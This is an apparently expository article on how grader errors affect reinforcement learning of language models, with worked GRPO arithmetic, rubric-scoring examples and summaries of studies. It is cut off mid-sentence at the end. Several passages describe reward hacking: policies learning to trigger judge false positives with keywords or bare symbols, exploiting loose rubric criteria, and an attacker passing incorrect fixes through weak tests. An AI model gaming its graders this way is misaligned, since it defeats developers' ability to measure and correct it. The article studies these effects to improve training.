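# Grader Errors and Reward Weights in Training AI Systems on Separately Graded Parts of an Output

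## How does a grade become a training signal?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an output, something scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after the initial training on text. They used it widely for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and have since extended it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, where another model often scores the output against a list of criteria.

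All of these scorers make mistakes. The algorithm trains the model to get higher scores, whether or not those scores reflect the quality the designers had in mind, so the mistakes affect what the model learns. Their effect depends on how the algorithm calculates the update from the score, and describing that calculation requires a few terms.

The model in training is the *policy*, which assigns probabilities to possible responses. One response sampled from it is a *rollout*. The *grader* is whatever scores the rollout, and is called a "verifier" in many papers. The *reward* is a single number, computed from the grade or grades, that the algorithm is meant to increase. In the simplest case, the grader returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and that number is the reward.

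Five kinds of grader are in common use:

- An answer-matching rule extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, character by character, within a numerical tolerance, or by symbolic algebra. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, could use exact string matching because every answer in their school mathematics problems is a whole number. On other problems a rule that strict may reject "0.5" where the reference has "1/2".
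- A test suite runs the output. For a program this means unit tests, small checks that feed in an input and compare the result with the expected one.
- A judge model is a general language model with a prompt asking it to assess the response, with or without a reference answer.
- A reward model is a model that developers have trained specifically to score outputs, often on people's comparisons between pairs of responses.
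- A person reads the output and marks it. People are expensive, so their marks often go into training a reward model instead of grading each rollout directly.

### From grades to an update

Most of the work on grader errors in this setting uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, or a close variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, introduced the method as a cheaper alternative to PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it: the algorithm samples a group of *G* rollouts for the same prompt and takes the group's own average reward as the expectation. Each rollout *i* with reward *r* then gets an *advantage*:

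$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how much they differ. The numerator is how far the rollout scored above or below the group's mean, and dividing by $\sigma$ puts advantages from different prompts on a common scale. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. When the grade is for the whole response, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a correct line of algebra in a solution with a negative advantage is made less probable along with the rest of the solution. Other terms in the method limit how far the policy moves.

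*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies grading errors on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. If the policy attempts this problem eight times and gets it right twice, and the grader makes no errors, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

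Now let the grader err on a single rollout.

| What happened in the group of eight | Number accepted | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, no grading error | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct, grader also accepts a wrong one | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two correct, grader rejects one of them | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| None correct, no grading error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
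| None correct, grader accepts a wrong one | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

In the second row, the wrong answer gets the same push as the two right ones, whose push falls from +1.73 to +1.29. In the third row, a correct answer is among the rejected, so the update makes it less probable. The formula uses only the marks, so the third and fifth rows have the same numbers even though one update makes a right answer more probable and the other a wrong one.

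The +2.65 is large because the group is nearly unanimous. Its standard deviation is small, and dividing by a small number inflates the advantages, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes for questions with nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong. The figure overstates the size of the whole update, though. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what one prompt contributes when the grader accepts *k* of *G* rollouts:

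$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to move the model's parameters to make the accepted rollouts more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the rejected ones. The factor in front is again the group's standard deviation, which is 0.33 for one accepted rollout in eight, 0.43 for two and 0.50 for an even split. A single accepted rollout therefore makes the prompt's multiplier somewhat smaller, but $\bar{s}_+$ then comes entirely from that rollout. If its answer is wrong, the average contains no correct answers to dilute it.

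When the marks all agree, as in the fourth row, there is nothing to compare and the prompt produces no update. This happens often. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would all get the same mark on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. A grading error can make such a group produce an update. Suppose the policy cannot solve a problem at all, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, independently each time. The chance that it accepts at least one of eight is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so in about a third of its groups, a prompt that should have produced no update pushes the policy towards some wrong answer.

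Two variants of GRPO handle the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does not divide by it, so the lone accepted rollout gets 1 − 0.125 = +0.875. DAPO, which also makes several other changes, discards the unanimous groups. The figures above divide by *G* when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by *G* − 1 gives +2.47 instead of +2.65, and *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a different policy update, lists this choice among those that affect the advantage estimate.

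### Kinds of grading error

The *true reward* is the score an error-free grader would give. Egashira and colleagues call it the oracle reward and track it separately from the reward the actual grader gives, because training uses only the latter. The two can diverge, and a rising training curve does not show whether they have.

A *false positive* is a bad output that the grader accepts, and a *false negative* is a good output that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of bad outputs accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of good outputs rejected. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's J, a measure of how well the grader separates good outputs from bad ones. The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose 5 of 100 rollouts are correct and both rates are 10%, so the grader is right nine times in ten. On average it accepts 4.5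 correct rollouts and 9.5 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the rollouts that training reinforces are wrong.

Whether a grade is an error also depends on what the designer wanted. A rollout can reach the correct answer, 79.637, through two mistakes that cancel out. Accepting that rollout is a false positive if the designer wanted valid reasoning, but not if the designer wanted only a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make this point in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of grader error.

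Error rates do not show how errors are distributed over outputs. Egashira and colleagues classify errors by this distribution, and the rest of the subject relies on their distinction. An error is *random* if, given whether the output is good, it does not depend on anything else about the prompt or the output. The standard model is a weighted coin flip that reverses, for example, one verdict in ten. The policy cannot affect the rates of such errors, so they stay constant during training.

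A *systematic* error depends on some property of the prompt or the output. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one grader rejected correct answers in a particular mathematical notation, another accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and a third accepted anything containing a chosen keyword. The rates of these errors can change as the policy's outputs change. If rollouts in the penalised notation keep scoring lower than the rollouts they are compared with, the policy uses that notation less often, and the false negative rate falls even though the grader stays the same.

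False positives can have the opposite effect. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. If the trigger is a keyword that appears in one rollout in twenty, it will turn up in many groups of eight, and where the other answers are wrong, the rollouts containing it will receive the large positive advantages in the table. A keyword that the policy never writes is harmless, however reliably it would trigger the error. The update raises the probability of whatever got the reward, so the model doesn't need to have noticed the flaw or to intend anything.

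### Grading an output in parts

So far, each rollout has had one grade. Many tasks have no single answer to match, so developers often write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, usually with weights. Each separately graded part or aspect of an output is called a *component*. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 medical conversations.

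Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on such lists. One of their prompts concerns a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (his blood is dangerously acidic) and a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents per litre. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? The reference answer calculates a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, then recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. Suppose a rollout reads: "The formula gives a full requirement of 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours. A base deficit this large means severe acidosis." Here it is against four of the seven criteria in their rubric, with the weights from their example:

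| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula correctly | 5 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | yes |

The reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j} = \frac{5 + 5 + 2}{16} = 0.75$$

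where $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds criterion *j* met and 0 otherwise. A grade for correctness alone is the special case with one criterion, as Gunjal and colleagues note. The reward then goes into the GRPO formula like any other. With several criteria a grading mistake no longer flips the whole reward. If the judge wrongly credits the missing explanation, the reward rises from 0.75 to 1. If it wrongly denies the point about the base deficit, the reward falls to 0.625. The size of the damage now depends on which criterion the grader got wrong.

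The components of a reward can come from different kinds of grader. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on clinical decisions for hospital patients, trained models on the sum of a rubric score between 0 and 1, a format reward of 0 or 1 for following a prescribed layout, and a reward for using the right tags. Following the layout therefore earned as many points as a perfect rubric score.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists criteria that apply to tokens, reasoning steps, whole responses and checklist items. These criteria split an output in one of two ways. The table above splits it *by aspect*, so each criterion is a question about the whole answer. Splitting *by position* cuts the text into consecutive pieces, such as claims, segments or steps, and grades each piece.

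How an answer is split affects which faults a grader can find. Splitting the bicarbonate answer by position gives three sentences, all true, so it gets full marks. The grader misses its one fault, an omission, because an omission has no position in the text. But each piece's grade applies to a known location, so the algorithm can credit or blame those particular tokens, which a score for the whole answer does not allow.

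Reasoning steps are the most studied case of splitting an output by position. *Outcome supervision* grades only the final result, while *process supervision* grades each intermediate step.

Outcome supervision takes little effort when a rule can check the result, but step grades are harder to get. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Each label was "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and they used the labels to train a *process reward model*, which grades individual steps. GRPO can use such grades directly. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, the algorithm normalises the step scores of the whole group together.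 A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, so a grading error on a late step affects the advantage of every earlier token.

This raises three questions. How do grading errors affect the policy, given how often graders make them and whether the policy can learn to trigger them? What changes when developers split the grade into weighted components? And if the grades are unreliable either way, is it better to grade the steps or the result?

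## How often are graders wrong, and in which direction?

Researchers usually measure a grader's errors by running it on a fixed set of outputs and comparing its verdicts with a reference they trust more, such as a longer test suite, a panel of stronger models or a group of people. The reference has errors too, so a published error rate measures how often the grader disagrees with that reference.

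### Answer-matching rules and test suites

Matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, because they accept an answer only if they can establish that it equals the reference. They often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form and rarely accept wrong ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general-science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers.

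In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured false negatives without a human reference by rewriting 4,990 reference answers (2,000 of them synthetic) in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of such a rewrite must be a false negative. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they are supposed to handle. Two of them, both settings of the Math-Verify library, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. Under the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from white space and punctuation, which should be easy to fix. Models don't produce these rewrites in the proportions that Xin did, so the percentages don't carry over directly to training, but they show that a checker's error rate depends heavily on its settings,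 which papers rarely report.

Some graders err in the other direction and accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. Its false positive rate on off-by-one answers averaged 16%, but it rejected every such answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Checkers that test only a proxy for the intended property also tend to accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models should state a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels that the rule predicts, so a plain list of labels passes.

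Test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a wrong program can still give the right output on every input tested. According to the same survey, an 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. The original tests for MBPP, a similar set, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer suite rejects. The investigators inspected these apparent false positives and found that only about half of the programs were wrong, so the longer suite had rejected some correct programs.

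An automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. This figure measures how many tasks have tests that a deliberate search can defeat, not how often ordinary wrong fixes pass. The same study found an exception in which the error ran the other way. When language models wrote replacement tests, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct fix.

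### Judge models and reward models

Generative judges, which write out a verdict as text, lean towards accepting. The survey's figures allow a comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and also include a reward model that errs in the opposite direction:

| Grader | Tested on | False positive rate | False negative rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rule | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
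| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Correct answers and artificially corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Certain inputs raise the false positive rate far above these averages. When the response was only a symbol such as a colon, or a stock opening for a chain of reasoning, the 2024 models tested accepted it at very different average rates: Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. In a separate comparison, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9% of cases, but fooled discriminative verifiers, which output a score without writing any text, much less often. A later section covers policies that learn to produce such inputs.

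### Rubric judges

A judge using a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, so it has many more chances to be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these errors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. They used the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the reference for each verdict.

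| Judge | Medical: wrongly credited | Medical: wrongly denied | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call these false positive and false negative rates, but they are shares of *all* criteria, since the two columns and the agreement rate add up to 100%. The usual false positive rate is a share of the unmet criteria, and the usual false negative rate is a share of the met criteria. Suppose 30% of the criteria were met, which is about what the untrained policy managed in another of their analyses. GPT-4o-mini's medical false positive rate would then be 10.3/70, or about 15%, and its false negative rate 6.8/30, or about 23%. In that case, it wrongly credits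 more criteria than it wrongly denies only because more of them are unmet. Rubric judges do make most of their mistakes by wrongly crediting criteria, but we can safely say that their false positive rate is higher than their false negative rate only where the gap is wide, as with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, collected during training, by type of mistake. In 36%, the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer never stated. For example, a judge would make this mistake if it inferred from "give about 150 mEq" that the bicarbonate answer had explained why the first correction is partial. In the other 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example on the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the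 same proportions for both.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the three-model reference against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only about three to seven points below the strong judges. On the 2,000 questions above, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. The comparison is loose because the metrics and the answers differ, but the panel members evidently agree with each other much more than with the experts.

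Graders lean towards acceptance, but on graded scales they can score outputs lower than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human labels on nine sets of outputs. On yes-or-no criteria from HealthBench, the three models matched the human majority 70% to 80% of the time. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, all three gave lower average scores than people did. For essays by language learners, 36.3% of the human scores were at levels 4 and 5, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's scores. One possible reason is that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria leave out.

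### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric?

A judge can grade one criterion per call or, more cheaply, the whole rubric in one call. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one criterion influences the verdict on the next.

Whether strong judges grade criteria separately or together makes little difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues had their graders judge each medical criterion separately, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their three models both ways and reached the same conclusions about accuracy and shared errors.

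Whether a judge grades the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time matters more for weak judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods against the majority vote of three larger models. Judging the whole rubric at once was less accurate in seven of eight settings. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, it also raised the share of "met" verdicts, especially for criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Results for GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

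This leniency wastes rollouts in GRPO, because a judge that credits nearly everything gives many rollouts the same reward, and a group whose rollouts all tie produces no update. On science questions with the small judge and Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, the share of groups in which all eight rollouts tied rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The trained policies still differed only modestly, with the whole-rubric method ahead in six of 16 comparisons.

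### When people disagree

People disagree with one another about as much as judges disagree with them. Rao and Callison-Burch compared each human rater's score with the rounded average of the other raters' scores on the same item. Across the six graded sets with several raters, the two matched from 51% of the time, on the essays, to 73%. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges scored 79 to 81 macro-F1, which they describe as within the range of agreement between human graders reported in HealthBench and PRBench, a set of expert rubrics for professional work. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2023 study of preference labelling, where people pick the better of two responses, in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with each other.

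These figures measure how much people agree, not how often they are wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 people answer "yes" to a question and 40 answer "no" because its wording allows two readings. Two people drawn at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, and 40% of the people are "wrong" against the majority, yet all of them may have made no mistakes. Conversely, if everyone overlooks the same false claim, they agree perfectly but are all wrong. People can also disagree because they apply different standards, such as how much a grammatical mistake should lower an essay's grade. When readings or standards differ, there is no true reward until the designer decides which one should count.

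Even the way ratings are rounded when they are combined can create or remove an apparent error. Nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly halfway between two levels. When Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the labels up, Perplexity's Decider, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers without writing any text, scored the essays 0.46 levels below the labels. The difference vanished when they rounded down.

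A judge can also match human labels for the wrong reasons. On one set of long answers, the three language models matched 65% to 72% of the labels. A baseline that predicted the labels only from whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68%.

### Judges share their mistakes

If judges made independent mistakes, a developer could take a majority vote and most of the errors would cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the majority label was the reference.

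Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of judges, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. The average was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

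As the number of judges *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so at this level of correlation, adding judges would never produce the equivalent of three independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%, and weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The equivalent number of independent votes was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other language datasets, and 2.0 on a set of paired responses.

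Some shared "errors" could be items on which people disagreed and the models all took the minority reading. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed, but even ten such groups explained only 13.5% of the gap on the main dataset.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern between quite different kinds of grader. Jev, like the Decider, outputs only probabilities over permitted answers. They compared Jev's most confident mistakes with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models had given the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of cases, against 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Here too, the human raters had split on most of the items.

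Errors also cluster within a GRPO group. Gupta and Joshi report a study of matching rules in which failures across eight rollouts to one prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 0 means failures are independent and 1 means the whole group passes or fails together. Prompt difficulty may explain part of this. Where the matching rule is the cause, it rejects nearly all correct answers to some prompts and none to others. An average error rate of, say, 10% does not show this difference.

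### Error rates move during training

All of these rates describe a fixed set of outputs, and training changes the outputs. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a judge assessed answers from progressively stronger models without a reference answer. As the models got stronger, the same judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepted, rose from 32% to 83%. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Those models were not in training, so this is indirect evidence about what happens as a policy improves.

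Mahmoud and colleagues measured grader errors during training. Every 25 steps, they identified the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

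The share of wrong credits can rise even if the judge is not getting worse. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria in every interval. If the policy also learns to meet 60 new criteria, 40% of the new credits are wrong. If it later learns to meet only 20 per interval, the share rises to 67% with no change in the judge. Whether or not the judge has changed, more of what training reinforces is error, and a check made before training would not have predicted the increase.

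### Does a more accurate grader make a better reward?

A judge's average error predicts its effect on training less reliably than one might expect, partly because GRPO uses only the differences between rollouts' scores. Suppose four rollouts deserve scores of 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. If a judge adds 0.2 to each, its average error is 0.2, but the advantages are still correct because the group's mean also rises by 0.2. If a judge gives all four 0.60, its average error is only 0.05, but every advantage is zero and the scores provide no training signal.

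Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice when they trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and science questions and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results. When the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, its measured accuracy fell in all four settings, but the trained policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. Their explanation is that the finer scale left fewer rollouts tied. The accuracy figures are not quite comparable, because a rating one point off counts as only a tenth of an error. The gains were small, averaging 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, but replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with GPT-OSS-20B, with both giving yes-or-no verdicts, gained the same amount on average.

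Gupta and Joshi collect other cases where grader accuracy made little difference to the results of training. The checker xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. The leaky MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. In another study, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test of reward models, yet training with it produced better policies.

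Large differences in accuracy matter. In one of the surveyed studies, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy seems to distinguish bad graders from good ones, but not to show which of the good ones are better.

Agreement between judges is no better a guide to how easily a policy could exploit them. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and a second model confirm which responses did so. They tested rubrics from six sources, and the rubrics with the highest agreement between judges were not the hardest to exploit. When they rewrote the criteria of one rubric set to close its loopholes, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges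 fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

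## Do random grading errors change what a model learns, or only how fast?

Graders that get one verdict in ten wrong are common, yet models trained on their grades usually improve. The reason is easiest to see when errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good. Youden's J then determines which way the policy moves on average.

### Why the signal shrinks by J

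Take a grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. On average, a right answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. In general, let $r^*$ be the true reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), $\tilde{r}$ the grade actually given, $\rho^+$ the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false negative rate. A wrong answer has an expected grade of $\rho^+$ and a right one $1-\rho^-$. Gupta and Joshi write both cases as one formula:

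$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^* = \rho^+ + J\,r^*$$

The first term is a bonus that every rollout gets, right or wrong. It raises the group's average by the same amount, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts that average, leaving the true reward multiplied by J.

Suppose the policy gets 5% of its rollouts right. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are right and 950 wrong, and this grader accepts 40 of the right ones and 95 of the wrong ones. About 70% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong, but the update still favours right answers:

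| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade without errors | 1 | 0 |
| After subtracting the mean, 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Average grade with errors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| After subtracting the mean, 0.135 | +0.665 | −0.035 |

Each number in the last row is 0.7 times what it would be without grading errors, which matches J = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. Right answers make up 5% of what the policy writes but 30% of what the grader accepts, so reinforcing accepted answers increases the share of right answers.

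Individual updates are much less reliable than the average update. In about 38% of groups of eight, every answer is wrong but the grader accepts at least one. Because the errors are random, every wrong answer in such a group is equally likely to be accepted, so the pushes towards them cancel out over many groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor. In this example, the errors raise the standard deviation of the grades from 0.22 to 0.34, so in very large groups the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers shrinks to 0.45 of its error-free size. In groups of eight, the expected update shrinks to about 0.63 of its error-free size. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its factor is exactly J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) uses this to undo the shrinkage when the error rates are known.

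### Three regimes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for what happens to a single prompt over the course of training. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives a bad response. In the simplest version, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad response,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the grades. The factors *p* and 1 − *p* make the change zero when the policy is always wrong or always right, because the group then contains nothing to compare. Everything else on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

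- If J is positive, the share of bad responses falls towards zero.
- If J is zero, the grader accepts good and bad responses equally often, and there is no systematic change.
- If J is negative, the grader accepts bad responses more often than good ones, and they take over.

According to Rad and colleagues, random grading errors slow training but don't change what the model eventually learns, as long as J is positive. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a grader whose J is 0.5 as with a perfect one.

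The result holds only if the errors are random, the steps are small, and the groups are large enough for averages to describe them. It also requires that nothing holds the policy near its starting point and that training continues for as long as it takes. The policy must sometimes produce a good response, since a prompt that starts at *p* = 1 stays there. The equation treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out anything the model learns on one prompt and applies to another.

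Even under these assumptions, noise can slow training by more than a constant factor. With an error-free grader, $\sigma$ shrinks as the policy approaches perfection, and dividing by it keeps the updates from fading too quickly. With false negatives, some good responses keep failing, so $\sigma$ stays well above zero and the updates fade faster. Late in training, the share of bad responses then falls in proportion to 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*², where *t* is the total training time. Halving that share means doubling the total training time, compared with multiplying it by about 1.4 without false negatives.

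### Experiments with flipped grades

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated a test suite as the error-free grader and randomly flipped its verdicts at set rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
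|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

In the experiment, learning stops and then reverses where the equation predicts. The evidence that noise affects only the rate of learning is weaker. Every noisy run finished below the clean ones, and all runs stopped after the same number of steps, so it is unclear whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. Rad and colleagues also leave this open.

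The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm learning more than false negatives do. The grader with no false negatives did worse, which is the opposite of what Rad and colleagues' formulas for late training predict, although they say the result supports those formulas. Early training offers a better explanation. For a prompt that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, their equation predicts that learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the grader that makes only false negatives. That grader accepts few answers, so $\sigma$ is small and the advantages are large. The expected update is still about 1.25 times as large in groups of eight, even though many of those groups would get no accepted answers. Which kind of error does more harm at the same J can therefore depend on how far training has progressed.

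Lv and colleagues (2025), whose results Gupta and Joshi report, found that a policy could tolerate even more noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for a random share of the questions. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, J was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. When they flipped the rewards for 50%, J was zero and the model did not learn.

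Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests passed, and in the main experiment they inverted every test result in some groups of 16 rollouts. They then evaluated the model on 90 other problems with the real unit tests. Its average score over two fixed checkpoints late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 20% of groups inverted, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%.

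The results support a small loss better than no loss. The loss at 20% is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems.

At 50% noise, the average fell to 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, but runs varied hugely and the best checkpoints averaged 0.599. This was not a pure test of J = 0, because the researchers never inverted the −0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked code block, so the policy could still learn the format. Some of the improvement at lower noise rates may also have come from learning the format.

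### The same error rate can do different damage

Inverting a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It replaces each reward $r_i$ with $1 - r_i$, so every advantage keeps its size and changes sign. If this happens with probability *p* (here the noise rate), the expected advantages are

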